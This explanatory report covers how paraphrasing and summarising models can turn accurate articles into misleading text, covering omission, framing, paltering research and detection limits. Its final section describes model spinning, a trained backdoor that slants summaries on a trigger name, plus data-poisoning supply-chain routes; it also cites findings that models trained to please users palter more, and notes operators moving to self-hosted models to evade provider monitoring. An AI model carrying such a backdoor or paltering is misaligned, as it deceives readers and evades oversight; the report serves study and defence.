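# Misuse of paraphrasing and rewriting models to turn true source material into deceptive text, and whether safeguards can detect it

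## What rewriting models are and what it means to detect a deceptive rewrite

A rewriting model is a program that paraphrases, summarizes, or translates a text, or rewrites it in another tone. People use these models for ordinary purposes, such as shortening a report or translating a news story. Someone can also give one an accurate article and publish a misleading version of it. The new version is a deceptive rewrite if its maker meant it to give readers a false belief that the accurate original, or source text, would not have given them.

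Research on the misuse of language models has mostly studied rewriting that disguises text that is already deceptive. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who change the style of a deceptive claim so that detectors miss it, while keeping its meaning. A rewrite that makes true source material deceptive changes the meaning instead, and may leave the style ordinary. Whether a safeguard can detect such a rewrite depends on how the rewriting works and on what counts as detection.

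### How a model produces a rewrite

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token on the list. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a list cut down to four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

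In rewriting, the text that the model starts from includes the source. If x is the source text and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the rewrite, the probability of the whole rewrite is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In this formula, the source only affects how likely each word is, and no term compares a finished sentence with the source. Rewrites are usually faithful because the source makes the right words likely. For example, an article about a fire in Lyon makes "Lyon" a very likely token where the rewrite names the city. But this tendency comes from training, and different training or a different instruction can change it.

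Because the draw is random, two runs on the same article can also produce different texts. Operators control how much the texts vary by dividing the scores by a number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely.

Training sets the model's internal numbers. Developers run the model on training text, where the next token is already known. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, meaning only the token that came next in the text. The penalty is about 0.8 for a probability of 0.44 and about 2.5 for 0.08. The developers then adjust the numbers to lower the average penalty.

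### From dedicated models to written instructions

Researchers first built neural rewriting systems for one task at a time. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one network to turn an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second network to produce a French sentence from that list. Models that learn to map an input text to an output text in this way are called sequence-to-sequence, or seq2seq, models.

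The best-known later models, BART, PEGASUS and T5, keep the encoder for the input and the decoder for the output, and add a first stage of training that needs no human-made examples. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained BART to restore ordinary documents after blanking out 30% of the tokens and shuffling the sentences. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained PEGASUS to regenerate whole sentences that had been removed from a document. They removed the sentences that shared the most words with the rest of the document, on the theory that regenerating important sentences is close to writing a summary.

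A second stage, fine-tuning, uses pairs of texts, and whoever supplies the pairs decides what counts as a good output. One standard collection, XSum, has 227,000 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. Fine-tuning can work with far fewer pairs. Zhang and colleagues used only 1,000 and beat the previous best results on six of their twelve test collections.

T5 moved part of the control into the input. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the 2019 paper on T5, describes one format for every task, with a short prefix such as "translate English to German:" that specifies the task. General language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama take this further. They have only a decoder, so the instruction and the source text go in as one string, and the model generates the rewrite as a continuation. Developers teach these models to follow instructions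 by training them further on many instructions paired with suitable responses.

In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) took many of their training pairs from Wikipedia's revision history and used the editor's note on each change as the instruction. They held that a rewrite should generally preserve the overall meaning, and they had to enforce this separately. They used a second model to estimate entailment, which holds when one text must be true if the other is. They counted an output as bad if it scored below 0.7 in either direction, source to rewrite or rewrite to source.

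Even so, the paper's own sample rewrites change what the source says, though nobody was trying to deceive. The source, a paragraph on feeding children, says that every food belongs to one of the basic food groups and mentions dairy, vegetables, grain, meat, and fat and sugars. The easy-reading version lists five groups, adding fruit, which the source never mentions, and omitting fat and sugars. The summary also lists five groups, but it includes fats and sweets and not fruit.

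Readers already preferred a prompted model to fine-tuned ones in 2022. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), annotators compared three summaries of each of 200 recent news articles. They preferred GPT-3, working from a one-line prompt, for 58% of the CNN articles, and BRIO, a model fine-tuned on news summaries, for 36%. For the BBC articles, they preferred GPT-3 for 57% and the runner-up for 30%. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards. For misuse, the change of method probably matters more than the margin, because giving text a new slant may now require one sentence of instruction instead of a collection of slanted examples.

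### Many acceptable rewrites, and scores that do not measure truth

The annotators in that study often disagreed, and all three preferred the GPT-3 summary for fewer than 30% of the articles. A news story has many acceptable summaries, and different instructions produce quite different ones. Goyal and colleagues show this with two GPT-3 summaries of a CNN report that a federal judge had dismissed Donald Trump's lawsuit against Hillary Clinton. Both are fair responses to their instructions. Asked for two sentences, GPT-3 reported the dismissal and the judge's reasons. Asked to focus on Trump's lawyer, Alina Habba, it reported the plan to appeal and her attack on the ruling, but never stated outright that the judge had dismissed the case.

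This freedom makes rewrites hard to grade, and for years researchers relied on counting shared words. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures how much a machine's text overlaps with one a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. BLEU scores translations in a similar way, using sequences of one to four words.

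Lin (2004), who devised ROUGE, used three short sentences to show a limit of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same scores on both metrics, because each contains three of the reference's four words and one of its three word pairs. Yet the second candidate reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L scores the two differently because it accounts for word order.

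Taking word order into account does not help a similarity score detect a missing "not". *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) uses the sentence "Do not postpone what you seek to do". Deleting "not" leaves seven of the eight words in the same order, so the new sentence scores about 0.93 out of 1 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L even though it gives the opposite advice. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which Wahle offers as paraphrases, score zero because they have no words in common.

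With real systems too, a good overlap score is no evidence that a rewrite is honest. BART beat earlier models by about six ROUGE points on XSum, yet one of the sample summaries that Lewis and colleagues print attributes a coral reef study to the journal *Science*, which the source text did not support. Conversely, the GPT-3 summaries that readers preferred scored more than seven ROUGE-L points below BRIO's. A later score, BERTScore, compares words by similarity of meaning, so rewording lowers it less, but *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) finds that neither it nor ROUGE can detect factual inconsistencies.

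### Where the rewriting step sits, and how it can go wrong

In an ordinary publishing pipeline, one script fetches an article from a feed, a second sends it to a rewriting model with a stored instruction, and a third posts the result. Publishers can legitimately produce sports summaries and translated news this way. Because the steps exchange only text, the posting script receives no record of how the model produced the article, so someone can alter the middle step without changing the rest of the pipeline.

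The easiest part to change is the instruction. Operators usually store it in a system prompt, which is text that the software adds before every input and readers never see. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a system prompt for a grammar checker, with an instruction to rewrite text while "preserving the original meaning as closely as possible". Anyone with access to the prompt can delete those words and ask instead for a hostile tone towards some politician. CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites, used instructions of this kind to rewrite other outlets' reporting with a language model.

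The operator can also replace the model without changing the source articles, the website or the posting schedule. If the provider's model refuses to slant an article, or the provider might notice the requests, the operator can switch the script to a self-hosted model, which runs on the operator's own machines, where the developer can't monitor it.

The slant can also come from the model's training, in which case both the instruction and the operator may be innocent. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, point out that because training is expensive, many users download trained models from public repositories or outsource the training, and an attacker can exploit either. They demonstrated model spinning, in which a model slants its output only when the input mentions a chosen name. They argue that odd results for one name could go unnoticed for some time in a pipeline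 that produces a lot of text.

These routes leave evidence in different places. Anyone who can read the prompt or the provider's logs can see a changed instruction, and a substituted model shows up in the pipeline's settings. A trained slant appears in none of these places, so an investigator has to test the model's behaviour. A reader, or a platform that receives the finished article, has access to none of this evidence and must work from the text.

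### Three separate questions

"Detecting" a deceptive rewrite can mean any of three things. The first is provenance detection, or deciding whether a machine wrote the text and, if so, which one. The second is checking veracity, or whether the text's statements are true. The third is comparing the text with its source to see whether it conveys what the source conveyed.

Suppose a local paper reports that inspectors tested the tap water in 400 homes, that two had lead above the legal limit, and that the city has since replaced the pipes in both. A rewriting model turns this into "Inspectors have found lead above the legal limit in the city's tap water." The sentence is true, but a reader will think the water is contaminated across the city, which the report did not suggest.

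If an editor had typed the same sentence by hand, only the answer on provenance would change, and the reader would be just as misled. If instead the paper had misread the results and none of the homes was over the limit, a careful machine translation of its report would be false but faithful to its source. Only comparing a rewrite with its source shows whether the rewriting distorted it, and readers who see the rewrite on social media usually don't have the source.

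### True and false positive rates

A detector usually gives each text a score and flags those above some threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of texts it should flag that it does flag, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much without the other. Researchers often summarise the trade-off in one number, the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random text it should flag above a random harmless one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1.

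When deceptive rewrites are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of a detector's alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are deceptive rewrites, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the rewrites but also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless articles, so more than half of its 189 alarms are false.

The rates also depend on how the bad texts were identified. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-examined methods for detecting unsupported statements in language models' answers. Earlier tests had used ROUGE to sort right answers from wrong ones. The same methods did much worse when scored against labels closer to human judgment.

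A detector's true and false positive rates also depend on what it is meant to detect. Suppose a rewriting model produced 2,000 of those 10,000 articles, including the 100 deceptive ones, and most of the 2,000 are honest translations and summaries. A perfect provenance detector flags all 2,000 and no others. As a detector of deception, it has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 19%, and 19 out of every 20 articles it flags are harmless.

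## How a rewrite can mislead while keeping true facts

A rewrite can distort an accurate article in at least seven ways, four of which can leave every statement true. The table applies each of the seven to a line from an invented news story about a bridge.

| Operation | Source text | Rewrite | Is the rewrite true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a fact (negation) | Inspectors found no cracks in the bridge. | Inspectors found cracks in the bridge. | No |
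| Changing a fact (number) | Repairs will cost $2 million. | Repairs will cost $20 million. | No |
| Changing a fact (name) | The county owns the bridge. | The city owns the bridge. | No |
| Raising certainty | Road salt may have weakened a bolt. | Road salt weakened a bolt. | Unknown |
| Removing attribution | A rival contractor says the bridge is unsafe. | The bridge is unsafe. | Unknown |
| Omitting a qualification | The bridge closed on Monday for a routine inspection. | The bridge closed on Monday. | Yes |
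| Reordering for emphasis | The bridge passed its inspection, though one bolt needs replacing. | One bolt needs replacing, though the bridge passed its inspection. | Yes |
| Changing emotional tone | Repairs will take three weeks. | Repairs will drag on for three weeks. | Yes |
| Recontextualisation (moving a true statement to a new setting) | A lorry hit the bridge in 2011 and closed it for a day. | The same sentence, in a story about this week's faulty bolt. | Yes |

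If the source was accurate, changing a fact produces a false statement, which a fact-checker with good records can find. Raising certainty and removing an attribution are harder to classify. Salt may have weakened the bolt, and the contractor may be right, but the source doesn't establish either, so the rewritten claim is unsupported and might be false.

The other four operations change what the reader infers. Someone who learns only that the bridge closed on Monday may suspect a fault. An accident from 2011 looks like part of a pattern when it is mentioned next to this week's bolt. The reordered sentence has the same content as the original, but a reader who stops at the comma learns only about the bolt.

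These four can also produce false statements if the person or model rewriting the text is careless. If cyclists may use the bridge except at night, omitting the exception makes the sentence false. Changing the tone can also add a claim. Rewriting "residents asked about the repairs" as "frightened residents demanded answers" adds a fear that was not in the source.

### Five facts about a drug trial

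Omission is worth working through in detail, because every summary omits something. Suppose an accurate article reports five facts about a drug trial:

1. The trial ran at three hospitals.
2. Of 200 patients given the drug, 12 had headaches.
3. Of 200 patients not given it, 10 had headaches.
4. The difference could be chance.
5. The headaches passed within a day.

Suppose a source reports that a trial of a new drug took place at three hospitals, that 12 of 200 patients given the drug had headaches, and that 10 of 200 patients not given it also had headaches. A misleading rewrite keeps only the first two facts: "In a trial at three hospitals, 12 of 200 patients given a new drug had headaches." An honest short version keeps the second and third: "Headaches affected 12 of 200 patients given a new drug and 10 of 200 patients not given it."

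Both sentences are true, but many people who read only the first will conclude that the drug gives headaches to 6% of those who take it. The second shows that 5% of patients had headaches without the drug. The remaining difference of one percentage point is weak evidence that the drug causes headaches, because even if the underlying headache rate were 5.5% in both groups, two groups of 200 would differ by two or more patients about three-quarters of the time.

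Counting facts does not distinguish the two versions. Both have full support, meaning every statement follows from the source text, and both have 40% coverage, meaning they keep two of its five facts. The difference is that the third fact, unlike the first, changes what a reader should conclude from the second. If anything, mentioning three hospitals makes the misleading version sound more reliable.

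Readers draw the wrong conclusion because they assume the writer has included everything that matters. Linguists call one form of this a quantity implicature. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a question about who came to a party. The answer "Amy and Bonnie" suggests that nobody else came, but is still true if others did. Similarly, a reader told only about the patients who took the drug will tend to assume that the other patients were fine.

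Changing one verb would also turn the misleading version into an unsupported claim. In "The drug gave 12 of 200 patients headaches," the verb "gave" means that the drug caused the headaches, which the trial did not establish.

Ordinary news previews, the headline and image that appear when someone posts a link, can mislead in a similar way. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, call a preview misleading if it gives readers a substantially different impression from the whole article. In their example, a preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article describes public concern that aggressive operations are affecting ordinary immigrants. To test whether models can detect such omissions, the researchers collected 3,000 misleading previews and 3,000 others. The misleading previews usually had a local gap, such as missing background, and less often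 changed the framing of the whole story. Two language models labeled the previews, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed, so the collection probably leaves out subtler cases.

### Changing the frame of a headline

Framing means choosing which aspects of a fact to stress and which words to use. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested how much framing affects language models that evaluate news. Platforms increasingly use such models to sort and moderate articles, so a headline rewritten with a slant may influence a model before anyone reads it.

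The researchers wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events. One headline was an objective baseline. The other four used a negative verb, emotional wording with an approximate number, a positive slant, or a passive restatement. Four Chinese models (DeepSeek, MiMo, Dots and LongCat) rated every headline five times on each of two five-point scales, one for how misleading the headline was and one for how severe the event was.

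Emotional headlines raised the severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model, and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52 points. Ratings of the same event could therefore differ by roughly a point or more between the two. But the emotional headlines also replaced an exact number with an approximate one, so the emotional wording may not account for their whole effect, and the positive headlines are probably the cleaner test of tone.

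The models partly detected the slant, but it still shifted their severity ratings. They rated headlines with a negative verb as more misleading than the baseline, by 0.33 points for LongCat, 1.06 for DeepSeek, and amounts in between for the other two. They also rated the positive headlines as somewhat more misleading than the baseline.

Zhou and Zhang then supplied the article along with the headline. This cut the shift in severity by 54% for MiMo, 64% for LongCat, 75% for DeepSeek and 80% for Dots. The result suggests that having the full article can reduce a checker's bias, but it may help less if someone has rewritten the article too, since it could have the same slant as the headline.

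In a small human comparison, twenty people gave 600 ratings of headlines about the real events. They rated the negative-verb versions as 0.76 points more misleading than the baseline, which is within the range for the models. This shows that people can recognise a loaded verb when asked to look for one, but not that the verb misled them. Zhou and Zhang report no human ratings of severity, which would have tested that more directly.

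The researchers also collected 63,926 published headlines from three Chinese outlets between January and September 2026 and graded how strongly each one framed its subject. The two strongest grades, which cover suspense, threat and combinations of several devices, accounted for 6.8% of headlines at Xinhua, 10.1% at China News Service and 17.2% at Jingchu Net. For health news the share was 25.2%. A detector that flagged every strongly framed headline would therefore flag much ordinary journalism.

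### Restating claims by the hundred thousand

Zhou and Zhang's experiment covered 60 events, but a second 2026 project shows that a small model can reframe far more text. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) started with 191,817 short claims, some true and some false, that people had already checked against Wikipedia. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on one graphics card, restate each claim in five framings. The restating and checking took about 11 days on three cards.

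The instructions required the model to keep the assertion the same and add no facts. A second small model compared each restatement with its original, and 92.0% of the 959,085 restatements passed.

| Framing | What the model had to add | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | An unnamed expert or institution | 97.2% |
| Sensationalist | Sensational language | 96.1% |
| Emotional | Emotional language | 94.4% |
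| Prestige | An association with status or elite institutions | 91.3% |
| Consensus | A claim of broad agreement | 80.8% |

The 92% figure can include restatements that changed the meaning, because the checking model's instructions allowed extra information in support of the framing, as long as the main claim still answered the same yes-or-no question. For example, one original claim is that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas. The authoritative version credits this to "a widely recognized authority on historical figures", whom the original never mentions. The rewrite still says where Vaughan was born, but it adds a claim about who vouches for this that has no support in the source.

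Attributing a claim to an invented expert is the reverse of removing an attribution, and it might belong in the table as an eighth operation. A checker should catch the invented expert if it checks every statement in the rewrite, but it will miss it if it checks only the main assertion.

De Lima and colleagues also tested whether the framings affect people. They used all six versions of 40 of the claims, half of them false, and 120 participants made 2,400 judgments without looking anything up. Framing affected how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones (p = 0.23).

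The effect of framing appeared only among participants who said they knew the topic well, and even they accepted 66% of the false claims in their plain form. This group accepted false claims with emotional or prestige framing significantly more often than chance, but their acceptance of claims with authoritative or sensationalist framing was no different from chance. There is therefore some evidence that framing affects belief, but little evidence that dramatic rewording in general makes a claim more convincing.

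### How true news misleads large audiences

The best evidence that accurate material can mislead on a large scale comes from studies of ordinary news articles that people shared on social media. Neither of the two main studies tested machine rewriting.

Goel and colleagues began with a true headline from *The Washington Post*, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths", which the newspaper later replaced. The headline left out that most Americans had been vaccinated. If 800,000 people in a population of a million are vaccinated, and the vaccine cuts the risk of death from 100 to 30 in 100,000, then 240 vaccinated and 200 unvaccinated people die. The vaccinated make up 55% of the deaths even though the vaccine prevents 70% of deaths among those who take it. The people who shared the article were disproportionately those who also shared anti-vaccine stories from unreliable outlets.

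To test whether this was part of a pattern, the researchers used posts from a panel of more than 1.6 million US Twitter users between May 2018 and November 2021. They ranked mainstream articles by how often the same people also shared articles from outlets that regularly publish false content, adjusting for each article's popularity. They labelled the top 1% "co-shared" and compared them with articles from the same mainstream outlets that ranked outside the top 5%. Software reduced the texts to simple narratives of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles".

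Co-shared articles contained an average of 0.94 narratives that also recur in fake news or appear in claims that fact-checkers have rated false, compared with 0.58 for comparison articles. The co-shared articles scored higher in 17 of 18 statistical tests, and a difference remained after the researchers accounted for the political leanings of each article's audience.

Some of the articles were several years old, and users had put them in a new context, without rewriting them, to support claims about current events. Others had headlines that were less precise than their text. For example, *The Hill* reported in a headline that a top health expert had said vaccinated people were spreading the delta variant. The article was more careful and included the fact that experts were encouraging more vaccination to curb transmission.

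A narrative that matches one in fake news isn't necessarily false, and co-sharing data don't show why people shared an article or what their followers came to believe.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand came closer to measuring an effect on readers in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. They used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links popular on Facebook in the first three months of the vaccine rollout, and multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had seen the link.

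Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than unflagged vaccine-sceptical links, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. The researchers estimated that the unflagged links reduced intentions to vaccinate 46 times as much in total. According to *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the unflagged links reduced intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user and the flagged ones by 0.05.

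The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline, according to MIT Sloan, began "A Healthy Doctor Died Two Weeks After Getting a COVID Vaccine". The headline received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged misinformation combined. Most people who saw it probably never opened the article, which acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain.

These totals are predictions, based on survey answers, of vaccination intentions rather than actual vaccinations. An unflagged link may also be false, since fact-checkers may never have looked at it. Still, the gap is so large that moderate errors wouldn't reverse it. The finding matters for rewriting models because they can produce true but alarming headlines on request. Neither study provides evidence on whether machine-written versions would reach comparable audiences.

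### When slant becomes deception

A text can be slanted or incomplete without being deceptive. The *Chicago Tribune*, for example, may just have wanted a striking headline. Research on paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, gives a usable way to tell which texts are deceptive.

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, break a lie into three elements: the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener ends up with a false impression. Paltering has the first and third but not the second. One of their examples is a bridge player who tells people that "we got to the finals" of a world championship without mentioning that a tenth of the pairs do. They exclude cases where someone misleads by accident, even through negligence.

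They also suspect that paltering does more total harm than lying, because there may be only one or two ways to lie about something but many ways to palter, and palterers who get caught can claim they were misunderstood. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, but it fits rewriting well, since an operator who publishes the misleading version of the drug trial can say that every statement in it is true.

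True statements can mislead about as well as lies. In *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), 80 students played the seller of land that was worth much more for commercial use. A buyer trained by the researchers secretly planned to use it commercially. When the seller asked about the planned use, the buyer told the truth about it, lied, or tried to mislead the seller with a true statement, "we have only ever developed residential property before".

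Of the sellers who heard the truth, 92% believed the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% of those who heard the true but misleading answer and 3% of those who heard the lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the misleading answer and $45.2 million after the lie. When sellers later learned what the buyer had planned, they rated the buyer's honesty at 3.0 out of 7 if they had heard the misleading answer and 2.3 if they had heard the lie, which was not a significant difference. A second experiment, with 155 people online, also found no significant difference in how unethical they thought the misleading answer and the lie were.

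Harvard later investigated one of the authors, Francesca Gino, over data in other papers. Three of her four co-authors state in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who handled the data, that Gino did not collect the data for either experiment, and the fourth says he doesn't know.

A deceptive rewrite, like a palter, must create a false impression and be intended to do so. A slanted rewrite that leaves readers with no false belief is ordinary editorial choice, however obvious the slant. For example, a newspaper that dislikes the drug could print "Patients who took the drug had slightly more headaches (12 in 200, against 10 in 200)". This leads with the bad news but gives readers the figures they need to judge it.

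A rewrite is a mistake if it leaves readers with a false belief that nobody intended. A mild example is GPT-3's summary about Donald Trump's lawyer, which never stated the dismissal outright.

The same sentence can be deceptive or not, depending on the intent of the person using it. One operator might ask a model to summarise the drug trial in 20 words and get the misleading version by chance. Another might ask for a summary that makes the drug look dangerous and get the identical sentence. Only the second is a deceptive rewrite, but a reader can't tell the two apart. Likewise, the Post's headline could have been an honest attempt to report a change in the pandemic, and then become a palter when someone who understood the missing context posted it as proof that vaccines don't work.

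Evidence of intent usually has to come from outside the text, for example from a stored copy of the instruction given to the model. Without such evidence, a pattern across many rewrites may help. Careless omissions should favour different sides at different times. If an outlet publishes 500 rewrites and nearly all the missing qualifications would have helped the same politician, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But the pattern doesn't show who is responsible, because the slant may come from the model's training.

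The idea of intent applies less clearly to the model itself. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Bullshit* that researchers can treat the outcomes a model prioritises as its effective intent. Their example of paltering is an assistant that describes an investment fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. They found that training two Llama models, now several generations old, to satisfy users made paltering more frequent and more harmful. If this also holds for newer models, some may produce misleading rewrites that their operators didn't ask for.

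People also find these judgments difficult. Liang and colleagues asked human raters to look for paltering and three related faults, including empty rhetoric, in the models' answers. Agreement among the raters ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

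## Rewriting models trained to slant their output

The best-studied way to train a slant into a rewriting model is model spinning. A spun summariser might summarise almost every article normally but write a flattering summary of any that mentions a certain company. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this in 2021 and 2022 on summarisation and translation models that are tiny by current standards. Other researchers have since planted similar slants in newer chat models, usually with simpler methods.

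### How spinning differs from an ordinary backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Ordinary backdoors produce wrong answers, which anyone who knows the right answer can spot. For example, a backdoored program that sorts reviews into positive and negative might label a hostile review positive whenever it contains the trigger word.

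A spun model can slant its output without making a mistake of this kind only if the task has many acceptable outputs. An article, for example, has many acceptable summaries, and some are more flattering than others. Labeling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on has only one correct answer, so a model can't slant the labels without getting some wrong.

The slant also has to fit articles that the attacker has never seen. Some earlier backdoors inserted a fixed piece of text whenever the trigger appeared, but a stock compliment would look out of place in most news summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead used a second model to supply the slant. They thought it impractical to train the summarizing model on articles that mention the name, each paired with a flattering summary, because somebody would have to write the summaries by hand, and a new politician or product might not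 appear in enough articles.

### Two objectives and a weight between them

In ordinary training, the penalty falls as the model gives a higher probability to the summary that a person wrote. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added another penalty, which comes from a sentiment classifier, a model that estimates whether a text is positive or negative. Leaving out two smaller terms, the combined objective is

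total penalty = α × (summary penalty) + (1 − α) × (slant penalty)

The slant penalty applies to articles that contain the trigger, and it falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the summary is positive. The weight α ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is ordinary training and lower values put more emphasis on the slant. One of the two smaller correction terms keeps summaries of articles with the trigger close to the human-written ones, and the other discourages the slant in all other articles.

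The two models are hard to connect because a summariser produces probabilities for every token, while a sentiment classifier expects actual words. If the program picked the most probable word, a small change in the probabilities would usually leave the pick unchanged, which would give no indication of which way to adjust the summariser. The researchers therefore gave the classifier a mixture of words weighted by their probabilities. If the summariser gives "lion" a probability of 0.7 and "beast" 0.3, the classifier receives a mixture of the two in those proportions. Small changes in the probabilities then change the sentiment score slightly, and training can use those changes to adjust the summariser.

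Quality scores miss the slant partly because the model is also trained to write summaries that resemble human-written ones, which is what the scores measure. When the researchers removed the corrections altogether, almost every summary with the trigger became positive, but the ROUGE-1 score fell to nearly zero. With the corrections in place, the model had to produce slanted wording that still resembled a normal summary.

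One test article reports that a lion escaped from a South African park. The original model's summary scored 47.6 on ROUGE-1. A model spun to insult wrote "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa", which scored 56.2. The insult is only one word, and the rest of the sentence happens to match the human summary better.

A model spun towards negative sentiment added that the escape came a week after a lion had mauled a woman. The article mentions this attack, but it involved a different lion at a park near Johannesburg. This is recontextualisation, because the added statement is true but its new position makes the escaped lion sound like a killer.

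Other spun summaries contain factual errors. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), the first version of the work, includes two summaries of a story about the tyre company Michelin buying a smaller firm. The summary without the trigger gives the price as undisclosed and the one with the trigger gives it as £1.5 billion, so at least one of them must be wrong.

The slant is also hard to see in average scores because few test articles mention the trigger. If spinning lowers ROUGE by 2.4 points on those articles and they make up 1% of the test set, the average falls by only 0.024 points.

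### What spinning achieved

The main experiments used a version of BART with 140 million parameters (values learned in training) and a collection of BBC articles. For the trigger "Twitter", ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 39.3, while the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 69.5%. On articles without the trigger, the spun model's ROUGE-1 was 41.7, and 40.2% of its summaries were positive, almost the same as the original model's results.

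| Task and trigger | Quality, original model | Quality, spun model | Wanted sentiment, original model | Wanted sentiment, spun model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, "Twitter" | 41.7 | 39.3 | 41.2% | 69.5% |
| Summaries, "Marsha Mellow" | 41.7 | 39.4 | 41.2% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, "United Nations" | 41.7 | 40.9 | 41.2% | 50.9% |
| Summaries, "David Attenborough" | 41.7 | 41.0 | 41.2% | 49.6% |
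| German to English, "UdSSR" | 39.4 | 32.1 | 31.2% | 53.6% |
| Russian to English, "CCCP" | 29.7 | 25.2 | 34.5% | 48.1% |

Quality is measured by ROUGE-1 for summaries and BLEU for translations, and all the figures for spun models are for texts that contain the trigger. "Marsha Mellow" is a joke name that doesn't occur in the news collection, so an attacker could prepare a slant about someone before any coverage exists to train on. The triggers that produced more slant also reduced quality more.

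Translation quality fell the most, by 7.3 BLEU points for German to English. The researchers suggest that this is because the texts were short, so changing one word could alter the meaning. They also couldn't use their best method of inserting the trigger, which replaces a name in both the input and the output, because the two were in different languages.

Even for "Twitter", about 30% of the summaries were not positive. Some stories, such as reports of deaths, can't have a summary that is both coherent and positive. The effect also depends on where the name appears in the article, which the attacker doesn't control. Some failed outputs were strings of positive words unrelated to the story. Results also varied between collections, and on Newsroom, which draws on 38 publishers, the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

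These percentages probably overstate the effect on readers. The same classifier guided the training and judged the summaries, so the model may have learned wording that this classifier scores highly but people wouldn't notice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left testing persuasion on people to future work.

### Passing the slant to other people's models

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tries to get the slant into a model that somebody else trains and trusts, and may never run the spun model in public. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried three routes for this attack, in a setup where direct spinning had raised the share of positive summaries by 24.1 points.

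Poisoning the training data worked best. The researchers used a spun model to write 79,960 slanted summaries and added them to 204,045 ordinary examples. A clean model trained on the mixture became 12.5 points more positive on articles with the trigger. But slanted examples made up 28% of the mixture, which is a large share to hide from anyone who inspects the data.

The rise was 6.4 points when the attacker spun a general pre-trained model that the victim then trained to summarise, but only 3.6 points when the attacker spun a finished summariser that the victim then trained further on clean articles. The victim's training weakened the slant in both cases.

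The 2021 version of the work had already found that further training on clean articles could remove most of a slant. It lowered the sentiment score for articles with the trigger to 0.45, compared with 0.41 for a model that had never been spun. Setting a random tenth of the model's attention weights to zero beforehand gave the same result with a tenth of the training. An operator who uses a downloaded summariser without further training does not get this protection.

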